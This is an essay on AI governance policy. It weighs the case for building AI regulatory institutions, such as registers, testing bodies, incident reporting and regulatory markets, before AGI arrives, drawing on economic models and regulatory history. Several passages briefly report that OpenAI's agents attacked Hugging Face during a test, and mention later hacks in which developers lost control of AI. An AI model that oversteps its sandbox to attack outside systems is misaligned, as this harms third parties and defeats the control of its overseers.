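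Companies adopt the technology faster than this because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or banning it in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. They caution that their conclusions depend on their assumptions, one of which is that the technology's growth rate stays below the rate at which people discount the future (4% a year in the example). The 40 and 60 years therefore do not apply to AI that makes the economy grow several times as fast.

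Gans uses a simpler model with two periods and reaches a different conclusion. In his main version, society discovers harm only by using AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each period, with a 35% chance that it also does damage of 30. Using it for one period loses 0.5 on average (10 minus 35% of 30). But full use in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful. If people can stop at that point, they will continue only if AI is safe. There is a 65% chance of this, and it brings another 10, which adds 6.5 on average and raises the total to 6.

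The table gives the average total for this example under three sets of assumptions, without discounting. In the last column, laboratory tests have a 50% chance of detecting the harm if it exists, and using AI reveals nothing more.

| Use in the first period | Only use reveals harm; people can stop | Only use reveals harm; people cannot stop | Tests reveal harm; people cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
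| None | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Half | 2.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Full | 6 | −1 | −1 |

The best choice is full use in the first column, half use in the second and none in the third, even though the benefits, the damage and the chance of harm are the same in every column. Gans says he differs from Acemoglu and Lensman in assuming that society has to use the technology to learn, whereas they assume that society learns as time passes, however few people use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that society might learn something from early adoption, but leave that question to future work.

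Which assumption fits AGI depends on the type of harm. Gans points out that laboratory tests work less well when people change their behaviour in response to a technology. A test can show that a model writes good essays, but not whether students will stop learning to write. He is mainly concerned with harms of this kind, such as lost jobs and misinformation, rather than catastrophes. Dangerous capabilities are easier to find before release. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, developers learned of the danger without releasing that ability to the public, although the attack still harmed a real company.

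Regulators can also learn from limited use. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether to allow a system's immediate release or require a trial in a "sandbox", a restricted setting for experiments. If it required a trial, it would then use the results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it.

A government learns from waiting only if someone runs the tests. In the last column of the table, waiting is worth 3 when tests have a 50% chance of detecting the harm, 5.1 when they have an 80% chance, and nothing when nobody tests. Both sides of this dispute therefore need capable institutions. Acemoglu and Lensman's approach requires officials who can restrict a technology and judge when it has become safe enough, while Gans's requires officials who can notice harm quickly and stop it. Gans describes investment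 in the ability to reduce harm as a form of insurance.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. A company decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. It may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from a cap on scale that moves as the regulator learns, with no charge for staying under it. A company that scales up more slowly than the cap allows keeps the option of stopping if bad news arrives. They also note that slower scaling leaves more time to build institutions.

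The proof assumes that the regulator acts in society's interests and can enforce the cap perfectly, and it leaves out rival countries. But it helps explain why a regulator needs capacity early. Adjusting the cap as evidence changes requires good evidence, and a regulator with no evaluators would have to rely largely on what companies chose to tell it.

### Decisions that cannot be undone

People can learn from experience only if they can recover from the first bad one. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that recovery may not be possible with AGI. They expect AI that can do research to produce a century of technological progress in a decade or less, and to force people to make decisions that are hard to reverse.

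A dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who might desert him. With automated forces that always followed his orders, he could stay in power much longer. A company or country with a brief technological lead could claim resources in space before anyone else could reach them, then use those resources to make its lead permanent. Early laws about AI agents might also persist, as the internet's early technical standards have.

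Speed would make such mistakes more likely. If events had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought he and his colleagues would have taken a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

Irreversibility strengthens the case for building early. It makes D larger because the harm continues indefinitely, and w smaller because the first clear sign of trouble may come too late for anyone to respond. Some measures may also be possible only before AGI arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an agreement to share power after AGI. While nobody knows which country will be ahead, each has a reason to sign in case it loses, but a country that has already won has little reason to give anything up.

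Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project also warns that the effects of AGI may be irreversible. In *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority*, he answers the complaint that it is too early for new institutions by saying that they would take years to create and that nothing stops innovation in the meantime. This is only partly convincing. An agency can't block a product before it exists, but implant patents fell after a change in the law became merely possible, so companies may also react to rules they expect.

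Most of these dangers depend on very fast progress. If AGI spreads through the economy over several decades, people will have time to notice and correct many mistakes, and w will be higher. Rules can also be hard to undo, especially when licensed companies lobby to keep competitors out. Irreversibility is therefore a better argument for preparing for fast progress than for adopting permanent restrictions now.

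### Can a big enough disaster justify anything?

The RAND researchers warn that people can use the asymmetry argument to defend almost any amount of precautionary spending. The small model has the same weakness, because for any p above zero and any w below 100%, a large enough harm would justify building now.

Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone in the United States will die, and a 50% chance that a usable warning would come in time. Acting before the warning is then worthwhile only if the harm is at least about two million times the cost of acting. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so the deaths of 340 million people would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, which would justify spending up to $1.7 billion. Counting billions of future people too could justify far more. But people can imagine countless disasters with a probability of one in a million, and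 a government that spent $1.7 billion on each of a thousand such risks would spend $1.7 trillion.

One reply is that the risk from AGI is not tiny. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, uses the same $10 million to calculate that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year, or more than $310 billion (Stanford GSB, 2026), is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

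Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, for which the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. That shows how much a country has been willing to pay, though not that it spent wisely. His calculation answers the objection for anyone who accepts a risk near 1%, but not for someone who thinks the risk is one in a million. It also doesn't show that a regulator would reduce the risk more than, say, AI safety research would.

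Another reply is that the objection is much stronger against costly restrictions than against cheap capacity. Suppose an agency of evaluators costs $1 billion a year for 13 years, or $13 billion in all. A broad restriction on AI that lowers GDP by 0.5% would cost about $155 billion a year, or $2 trillion over the same period. With p at 20% and w at 50%, either policy is worthwhile only if the harm it would prevent is at least nine times its cost, which is $117 billion for the agency and $18 trillion for the restriction. Amodei feared that a single swarm of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The agency could pass this test by preventing one such incident, while the restriction would have to prevent a far larger catastrophe.

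People can also use the same argument against restrictions. Someone who believes that AGI would cure most diseases can claim that each year of delay would lead to tens of millions of deaths, and can multiply a small chance of that by the enormous loss. This objection applies much less to employing evaluators, because that doesn't delay anything by itself.

The agency may also cost more than its budget, because officials who can restrict AI may do so too readily, or legislators may give them badly designed rules to enforce. If creating the agency carried a 5% chance of causing the $2 trillion restriction unnecessarily, the expected cost would rise from $13 billion to about $114 billion, and the agency would have to prevent about $1 trillion of harm. If legislators could reduce that chance to 1%, for example by requiring a fresh vote before the agency restricts anything, it would have to prevent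 about $300 billion of harm.

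## Whether institutions built early would be the wrong ones

Premise 4 of the case for building now is that people can design useful institutions before anyone knows what AGI will look like. Long before AI became the usual example, scholars doubted that anyone could regulate a technology in advance.

### Too early to know, too late to change

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued that governments can easily steer a technology while it is young, but do not yet know what harm it will do. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes his summary of this problem: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." He argued that by the time governments know the harm, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

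For example, when cars were new, a city could have planned around them cheaply, but nobody knew that their exhaust would cause smog. In the 1950s, when Los Angeles already depended on cars, the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit identified their emissions as the cause of the city's smog (Parson, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, 2016).

Both sides of the argument about AGI cite Collingridge's dilemma. People who want to wait cite the first half, since nobody can yet foresee what AGI will do, while those who want to start now cite the second, since companies will defend AI once their business depends on it.

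Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can correct. According to Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he favoured choices whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to fix. Where nobody can tell how much a fix would cost, he preferred the option with the lowest fixed costs. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units and heavy capital spending, such as nuclear power stations and the space shuttle.

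He was writing about technologies, but institutions can have the same faults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government spends $100 million a year on evaluators and discovers after three years that it hired the wrong specialists. If replacing them takes another year, the mistake costs $400 million. Now suppose an equally badly designed licensing scheme costs the economy $10 billion a year. Officials take three years to notice, and repeal takes five more because the licensed companies defend it. That mistake costs $80 billion, or 200 times as much.

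The effects of a bad design can also make it look like a good one. Collingridge described how energy planners forecast high demand and built power stations to meet it, after which consumers used the extra electricity and the forecast seemed correct. Similarly, if only giant laboratories can meet the conditions for an AI licence, all other developers could be driven out, and officials could later look at the industry that remains and conclude that they designed the licences well.

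Parson reviewed about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found that the dilemma is real but rarely disabling. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, such as a new engine emitting a known pollutant. They also did well with nuclear reactors and airliners. Nobody could reliably calculate their risks, but a small number of competent organisations ran them and could build in several layers of precaution.

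Regulators did worse with loosely defined technologies, where one name covers many different activities. A rule based on the name restricts harmless work and misses dangerous work, and researchers can avoid it, as they did with clumsy attempts to ban cloning. Parson put AI in this group. Frontier AI now looks more like nuclear power in that only a few companies train the most capable models. A regulator designed around those companies would work as long as training stays too expensive for many others.

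He proposes adopting some controls earlier, while less is known, and letting officials tighten, loosen or redirect them as they learn. He admits that this would move some power from elected legislators to technical experts.

### The EU rewrites its draft

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act is the best test so far of what happens when legislators start early. As Hadfield explains, its drafters borrowed from product safety law and focused on what people would use AI for. Software that ranks job applicants would face strict duties, for example, while a spam filter would face almost none.

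This suited the AI of the time. A program trained on labelled scans to tell malignant tumours from benign ones has one use and an obvious owner, whereas the same large language model can write a birthday poem and screen job applicants. ChatGPT came out 19 months after the draft, and legislators hurriedly added duties for the developers of general-purpose models.

Critics can fairly say that the Commission missed the technology that soon dominated the debate. Its work had 19 months to become outdated, whereas an agency designed in 2026 for AGI that arrives in 2040 would have 14 years.

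However, legislators did fix the draft. They agreed on the new duties about a year after ChatGPT's release and kept most of the original structure for high-risk uses. If the EU had waited for ChatGPT and then taken the same three years and three months, the Act would have entered into force in early 2026, about a year and a half later than it did. Starting early therefore seems to have saved time even though the original design was wrong. The saving could be smaller than a year and a half, because a law written from scratch for general-purpose models might have passed faster.

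The EU was lucky that ChatGPT appeared while the AI Act was still a bill. Changing a law after it passes is usually harder, though the EU has since done so to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. Companies welcome a delay, so the postponement is weak evidence that legislators could add duties as easily.

The rewritten Act already has gaps. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research group LawAI, considers whether developers would have to report incidents like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It finds important limits to the duty and urges regulators to interpret the rules by their purpose, so that similar incidents do not go unreported. Two more incidents have since come to light, one involving RubyGems in May 2026 and the other a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. If LawAI is right, officials can close some of the gaps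 through interpretation, but only if they understand the incidents well enough to see what the text does not cover.

### Thresholds that go out of date

Governments have often decided which models to regulate by how much computation was used to train them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which, as Lawfare noted, was more than anyone had used at the time. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk.

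These thresholds become outdated quickly because algorithms improve. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2023 would need about 3.7 × 10^24 in 2026, which is below both thresholds. The estimate describes average progress at the frontier, and a smaller developer may not know all the techniques, but a few years are enough to make a fixed threshold unreliable.

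The same threshold can also cover too many models. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a company now using a tenth of the threshold amount would reach it within two years, when its model may be ordinary. Developers now also improve models by using more computation on each answer, which a count of training operations does not include.

The EU's legislators expected some of this. The Commission can change the threshold without passing a new law, and it can designate a model below the threshold if other evidence suggests it is dangerous. Hadfield and her co-authors also expected to move the threshold they proposed in 2023 for registering models, which they set just above GPT-4 because governments knew little about anything larger. They did not claim that models became dangerous at that point.

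A badly set threshold can do more harm in a rule about who may train a model than in a rule about who must send the government a description of one. Under a reporting rule, officials will read some useless forms and miss some important ones. The same error in a licensing rule could stop harmless research while a dangerous model goes ahead. Thresholds also go out of date, and regulators need experts to update them, which is a reason to hire those experts early.

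The American threshold had little time to become outdated, because President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, 15 months after Biden signed it. A change of government can end an early institution before new technology makes it obsolete, particularly when the institution rests on an executive order.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the idea of preparing for AGI's arrival is mistaken. They also call electricity and the internet "normal," so they are not claiming that AI is unimportant. They write in a heading in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

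"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of AI methods from the development of products that use them and the adoption of those products, with different limits on how fast each stage can move. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already knew.

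The gap between invention and adoption was still obvious in autumn 2026. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* observes that OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts claiming to settle 377 open questions in mathematics, while the columnist's bank still had no chatbot that could sort out a funds transfer.

If AI's effects arrive through slow adoption, governments will have time to see what needs regulating. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden fall in share prices that automated trading seems to have helped cause. New curbs on trading followed. They want policy to reduce uncertainty and to build resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. They oppose "nonproliferation", meaning keeping powerful AI in few hands by requiring licences or banning models that anyone can download. If everyone relies on a few models, one flaw affects everyone, as when worms spread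 through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

They also reject multiplying the harm from AGI by its probability. Car insurers can count past accidents and poker players can calculate odds, but nobody has a record of past AGIs or a precise model of future ones. If they are right, a government cannot calculate whether an agency is worth its cost, but it can still prepare. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

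Narayanan and Kapoor would replace the calculation with a test of robustness. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Their list of "no regret" policies includes more technical expertise in government, transparency requirements for developers, early warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents and whistleblower protection. They think these would be useful however AI develops. The best-known critics of preparing for AGI therefore accept premise 4 for much of what its supporters want to build. They would probably oppose a single powerful AGI agency, though, because they prefer several regulators that might even compete.

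Hadfield expects AI to disrupt the legal methods that would normally control it, so she doesn't think it is a normal technology in the relevant sense. For example, AI agents that make deals on their own have no legal identity, so it isn't clear whom a court could summon. Regulators can buy a car and take it apart, but the workings of the most advanced models are trade secrets. She also points out that governments regulate electricity as well as the appliances that run on it. She thinks officials who wait for harmful products to appear will know too little about the models underneath them.

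Recent events favour her on this point. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when no customer had adopted them, so slow adoption did not protect anyone. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 claim that risks come mainly from deploying AI, and that the speed at which developers improve their methods therefore matters less.

Two months before that attack, Narayanan and Kapoor had already narrowed the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had concluded in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI isn't normal. They still expected AI to affect jobs gradually because adoption is slow, but agreed that an attacker need not wait for organisations to change how they work. In their view, the danger from misuse depends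 on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. They wanted governments to help hospitals, schools and power grids find their own security flaws, and to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who did not cause them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They cite encryption as a cautionary example. The US government restricted its export and investigated a programmer for releasing it, then backed down, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

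They add that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, and that rivals can match the best models within months. More than two dozen researchers disputed the first claim in October 2026, when they proposed that governments halt production of chips that can train frontier models and allow only those that run existing models. Members of the group argue in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that the chip industry is full of bottlenecks. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and it depends on one German company, Zeiss, for their mirrors. Training models well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years.

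Both claims can be true, because governments may be able to stop anyone from advancing the frontier yet be unable to stop others from copying what the leaders did a few months earlier. However, the proposal does badly on Collingridge's test. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the proposal's co-author Wesley Holliday describes a "temporary but durable" stop of perhaps ten years. A durable stop is hard to reverse, even for people who have discovered it was a mistake.

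In the May essay, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments have invested too little in resilience, and that the US federal government has not acted even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support. Resilience needs an early start as much as a regulator does, since a hospital, for example, has to fix its computers before an attack. The two camps therefore disagree less about when to build than about what to build.

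### Proof before rules

The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on early evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, while those that wait for stronger evidence may be unprepared when a risk suddenly appears.

California faced this choice in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence.

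Rishi Bommasani and colleagues called for evidence-based AI policy in the same year. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also wanted developers to disclose more and governments to monitor harm after release.

Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of proof makes governments systematically neglect some risks. Tobacco companies, for example, used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. A demand for proof can also be circular. Suppose a legislator will support making companies report dangerous incidents only after seeing a list of such incidents. Companies don't yet have to report any, so the list stays short and the legislator votes no. Casper and colleagues conclude that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce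 evidence.

Hadfield adds that people inside AI companies hold much of the evidence and are bound to secrecy. Governments mostly know what the companies have chosen to tell them, so "no evidence of harm" may mean only that nobody with access has looked, or that those who looked haven't told the public.

The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. Narayanan joined Bommasani's call for evidence-based policy, and he and Kapoor also ask for "evidence-seeking policies." Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but in 2025 signed a law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The camps still disagree about how much proof a government needs before it stops a company from doing something. A sensible rule would require more proof for more burdensome restrictions, so a ban would need much stronger evidence than a reporting duty.

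*Radical Optionality* goes further and treats profound uncertainty about what transformative AI will be able to do as a reason to build. It argues that there is a real possibility such AI will arrive within ten years, and that governments will inevitably have to oversee a technology with such military importance, so they should build broadly useful capacity now. That works only if the capacity covers, say, thousands of agents working together as well as chatbots.

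### Capture and permanence

Regulatory capture occurs when the companies an agency regulates gain control of it or use its rules against their rivals. American aviation is a classic case. For forty years, a federal board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to enter the scheduled airline business and approved none.

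An industry that asks for regulation therefore attracts suspicion, and Vice-President JD Vance has said that AI companies are doing so (TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes an American standards body for frontier models, modelled on the one that supervises stockbrokers. The Decoder reports that it would start with voluntary tests, make them mandatory later and exempt start-ups and academics whose models are not at the frontier. The exemption would prevent the largest companies from burdening small ones, but it would not prevent them from capturing the regulator by influencing it, and Hassabis wants the industry to fund the body.

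An agency can be captured through its experts even if it restricts nothing. Genus and Stirling give the example of Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings were the basis for a safe exposure limit that turned out to be wrong. Most experts on frontier models come from the companies that make them, but a government with no experts of its own would depend even more on what those companies say. The risk of capture is therefore a good reason to fund several groups of experts who can contradict one another, rather than to have none.

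Agencies also tend to outlive their purpose. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that of 175 US federal organisations in 1923, 148 still existed fifty years later. But Congress did close the airline board at the end of 1984, while a separate agency continued to regulate aircraft safety.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people worry far too much about badly designed AI rules. She expects them mostly to slow AI down by accident, which she considers trivial beside the danger of regulating too little. She also thinks a halt would be unlikely to last very long, and compares fear of a permanent one to refusing water while on fire for fear of never being warm again.

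Past cases partly support her view. In the 1970s biologists paused early experiments in combining DNA from different organisms, and resumed them under stricter laboratory rules once they had assessed the risk. The scientists who complied with that pause wanted it to end, whereas the airlines that benefited from the board's restrictions wanted to keep them. Similarly, AI companies would probably want to end a halt that applied to all of them, while three or four companies that held licences would want to keep the licensing system.

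### Present harms, and what each objection rules out

Some critics say preparing for AGI draws attention away from harm AI already does, such as unfair decisions about jobs and credit. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, inequality and the erosion of democracy matter much more than catastrophes. A review in Jotwell adds that their case against drastic intervention does not extend to laws on present harms, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

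Legislators show little sign of having dropped these subjects. Hadfield counts more than 1,000 AI bills in American states by mid-2025, many of them still about biased algorithms. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, but late technical standards explain the delay better than a preoccupation with AGI does.

The table separates the capacity a government might build (expert staff and the power to obtain information) from the restrictions it might place on what companies may train or release.

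| Objection | Against capacity | Against restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can foresee the technology | Weak, if staff can change what they study | Strong, because a rule may have the wrong target |
| Thresholds go out of date | Some models go unreported | Harmless models stop and dangerous ones continue |
| Nobody has proved the harm | Weak, because capacity helps to find out | Strong for costly rules |
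| Companies will capture the agency | Applies, through its experts and data | Applies, and can also shut out competitors |
| The agency will outlive its purpose | Applies, mostly as wasted salaries | Strong, because the economy keeps paying |
| Present harms need the attention | Applies, because experts are scarce | Applies, because legislators' time is scarce |

Capacity does worst on the last row of the table. A specialist in biological weapons can do little for someone whose job application a program unfairly rejected, and a government that can hire only twenty people able to test advanced AI has to decide how many work on each problem. Some skills transfer, such as getting records out of a reluctant company and working out why a model behaved as it did.

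## Institutions that could be built without knowing the date

The objections to building institutions early apply mainly to restrictions, and much less to expert staff and the power to obtain information. Sarma and colleagues similarly sort policies by whether they depend on a date. They think some are worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a method nobody uses today. Their examples include technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums where countries can coordinate. Other policies make sense only on a particular timeline, such as strict safety requirements in the next few years if AGI is near, or a wait-and-see approach to jobs if it is far off.

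A rough calculation can separate measures that are worthwhile whenever AGI arrives from those that depend on the date. Suppose a measure costs c a year, prevents b of harm a year from existing AI, and will prevent a further B if it is running when AGI arrives. If b is at least as large as c, the measure is worthwhile whatever the date. If b is smaller, the government loses c − b every year, so the measure is worthwhile only if AGI arrives within B/(c − b) years.

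Suppose an office costs $20 million a year and prevents one $25 million cyberattack a year. It is worth having regardless of when AGI arrives. But suppose a restriction costs $10 billion a year more than it saves, and would prevent $100 billion of harm from AGI. It is worthwhile only if AGI arrives within ten years.

### A register of frontier models

One of the cheapest designs is the national register that Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2023 with Tim O'Reilly and Tino Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic. Developers would have to register their most advanced models before offering them in the country. For each model, they would disclose the number of parameters, how much computation and data they used in training, where the data came from, which safety tests they ran, and the model's known abilities and dangers. The model would not have to pass any test. The government would keep this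 information confidential, as it does with tax returns, and could penalise developers for leaving things out or lying.

Hadfield would rely on buyers for much of the enforcement. Governments already penalise employers who fail to check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country. Her scheme would likewise penalise a business that bought access to a model without checking that it was registered. An unregistered developer would therefore lose its commercial customers, even if it was based abroad, and officials would have less policing to do.

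The buyers' duty to check also gives the government a way to stop a model. Suppose a developer discloses that its new model can help design a pathogen, and officials realise that a rival's model already on sale probably can too. They suspend the rival's registration while they investigate. If customers' software checks the register every time it uses the model, the model stops working for them almost at once. Hadfield says such continuous checks would need new technical systems. Hospitals and other customers that depend on the model would also need a backup.

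Suspension works only on models that somebody buys. No customer checks the register when a developer uses its own model internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. To cover such incidents, legislators would have to require registration before internal use as well as before sale. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check the register when it downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, and runs it on its own computers.

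The register would be cheap. Developers already have most of the information, and an office of 30 specialists at $300,000 each would cost $9 million a year. The register would be useful for existing models, so the case for it doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. In 2025 Hadfield found no AI register in the United States, although China had registers for algorithms and chatbots. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers would have to register under New York's RAISE Act from November. A list of developers is a start, but it would give officials less information than a list of models.

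### A register of AI agents

An AI agent is a system that takes a general instruction, makes a plan and carries it out using tools such as email, websites and payment services. Suppose an agent running an online shop orders $50,000 worth of shoes and never pays. The supplier can sue only if it can find out who is behind the agent. In mid-2025 this was rarely a problem, because a person still had to enter a name and card details for each purchase. AI companies want agents that can work for days without human help.

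Hadfield proposes giving each agent a public and lasting identity, linked to a person or company that can be taken to court. Legislators would decide separately whether to make the user, the developer or eventually the agent itself liable for debts the agent incurs. Companies can already own property and be sued in their own names, and an agent with the same status would need assets or insurance to pay its debts. Private registers could identify agents to their own members, but outsiders would need a public register.

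Anyone doing business with an agent would have to check its registration, and the state could revoke that registration. An agent that nobody would trade with would earn its owner very little. This would work against fraud and unpaid bills, but not against an agent that breaks into a computer network, because the victim of a break-in never agrees to deal with the agent and so has no chance to check its registration. Agent registration is therefore mostly a way to protect commerce. It becomes worthwhile once enough agents do business by themselves, which could happen well before AGI. Hadfield knew of no American register of this kind in 2025.

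### Public testing bodies

A register of models shows which tests developers ran, but officials need their own testers to check the results. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, which are now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, respectively. Britain had given its institute's forerunner £100 million earlier that year.

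The RAND researchers report that the British institute has piloted tests of models before their release. They say public and private testing bodies lack the resources to keep pace with developers, and they want governments to fund testing continuously instead of through one-off grants. RAND does some of this testing itself, so it has an interest in the recommendation, but there is a good reason for it. Leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years, and answers leak into training data. A government that paid for one excellent test in 2026 might have nothing useful by 2028. Testers have to write new questions continually and keep some secret.

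Neither institute has a general legal power to make a developer hand over a model. Both depend on agreements that a developer could end, perhaps just when the test results became embarrassing. Giving testers a legal right of access would cost a government little, and the European Commission has had such a right since August 2026.

Testing bodies are among the RAND researchers' clearest examples of institutions worth having on any timeline, because they can test existing models before AGI arrives. The researchers add that evaluation skills would remain useful even if AGI came from a completely different method. This is plausible for many of the most important tests, since an evaluator can measure whether a system can break into a bank's network without knowing how the system works inside.

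### Reporting incidents

Tests before release will miss some dangers, so governments also need to hear about things that go wrong later. Under SB 53, a 2025 California law, developers report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and members of the public can report them too (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek penalties. The state's technology department must recommend updates every year, which gives legislators a regular chance to fix flaws in the law.

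California is already discussing one such correction to SB 53. The law defines catastrophic risk by events such as 50 or more deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the bar for reportable incidents is also high. In September 2026 Newsom asked for recommendations on covering a wider range of incidents in which developers lose control of AI, such as the recent hacks. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts he appointed proposed shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. A shorter deadline matters because another company could run the same kind of test and have the same accident within 15 days.

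Illinois and New York have laws similar to California's. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Incident reporting costs little and concerns accidents that are already happening, so the case for it doesn't depend on a forecast of AGI.

### Private regulators with public goals

Information alone does not stop a dangerous model. Governments lack the companies' inside knowledge, and no established science predicts how a new model will behave. Hadfield thinks this makes it hard for them to write detailed safety rules. Officials therefore leave the details to industry, so companies largely decide how much risk the public has to accept.

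She and Jack Clark of Anthropic propose "regulatory markets" as a solution. The government would set an outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. It would then license several private regulators, each of which would develop its own tests and procedures for achieving that outcome. Every developer covered by the scheme would have to sign up with one of them and follow its rules.

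Officials would mainly supervise the private regulators, and would suspend or revoke the licence of any that failed to achieve the outcome. With several regulators competing, the government could close one without leaving its clients unregulated. Competition would also give each regulator a reason to invest in better and cheaper tests.

One worry is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to many bad mortgage investments, and the banks selling them paid the agencies' fees. Hadfield replies that a regulator that fails the government's standard loses all its customers at once. How well this deters leniency depends on the regulator's chance of being caught. Suppose leniency would bring a regulator an extra $20 million a year, and its licence is worth $200 million. Leniency pays unless officials have at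 least a 10% chance each year of discovering it.

Officials could easily discover that a regulator is lax when the harm is common. If self-driving cars approved by one regulator crash twice as often as those approved by others, officials will soon see it in the accident figures. They would have less evidence about rare catastrophes. Suppose a lax regulator allows the yearly chance of a biological attack to rise from 0.1% to 1%. There is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without an attack, so its record will probably look as good as a strict regulator's. Officials would have to judge its methods instead, which requires much of the expertise that governments lack. Hadfield accepts that they would need some technical capacity, though perhaps less than they would need to regulate developers directly. Her argument is stronger for cars and hiring software than for biological weapons.

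The closest precedent Hadfield gives is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. It writes rules and can fine brokers or expel them from the market. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), must approve those rules. Unlike the regulators in Hadfield's scheme, FINRA has no competitors, and the SEC does not judge it by outcomes. Some scholars think it now behaves much like a government agency.

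Demis Hassabis proposes an industry-funded standards body modeled on FINRA. Because it would be the only regulator, developers could not shop around for a more lenient one, but a government would also find it hard to threaten it with closure. Its first stage would be voluntary, so it could start before any law passes.

### Auditors before audits

California considered something close to a regulatory market and then passed a much weaker law. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have let the attorney general choose private bodies to certify AI models for renewable three-year terms. If a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

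A later version added a state commission on AI standards, but legislators removed it in August 2026, along with provisions for state minimum standards. They also made clear that no developer would need an audit to operate in California, a change that the software trade association BSA welcomed. Newsom signed the bill on 9 September.

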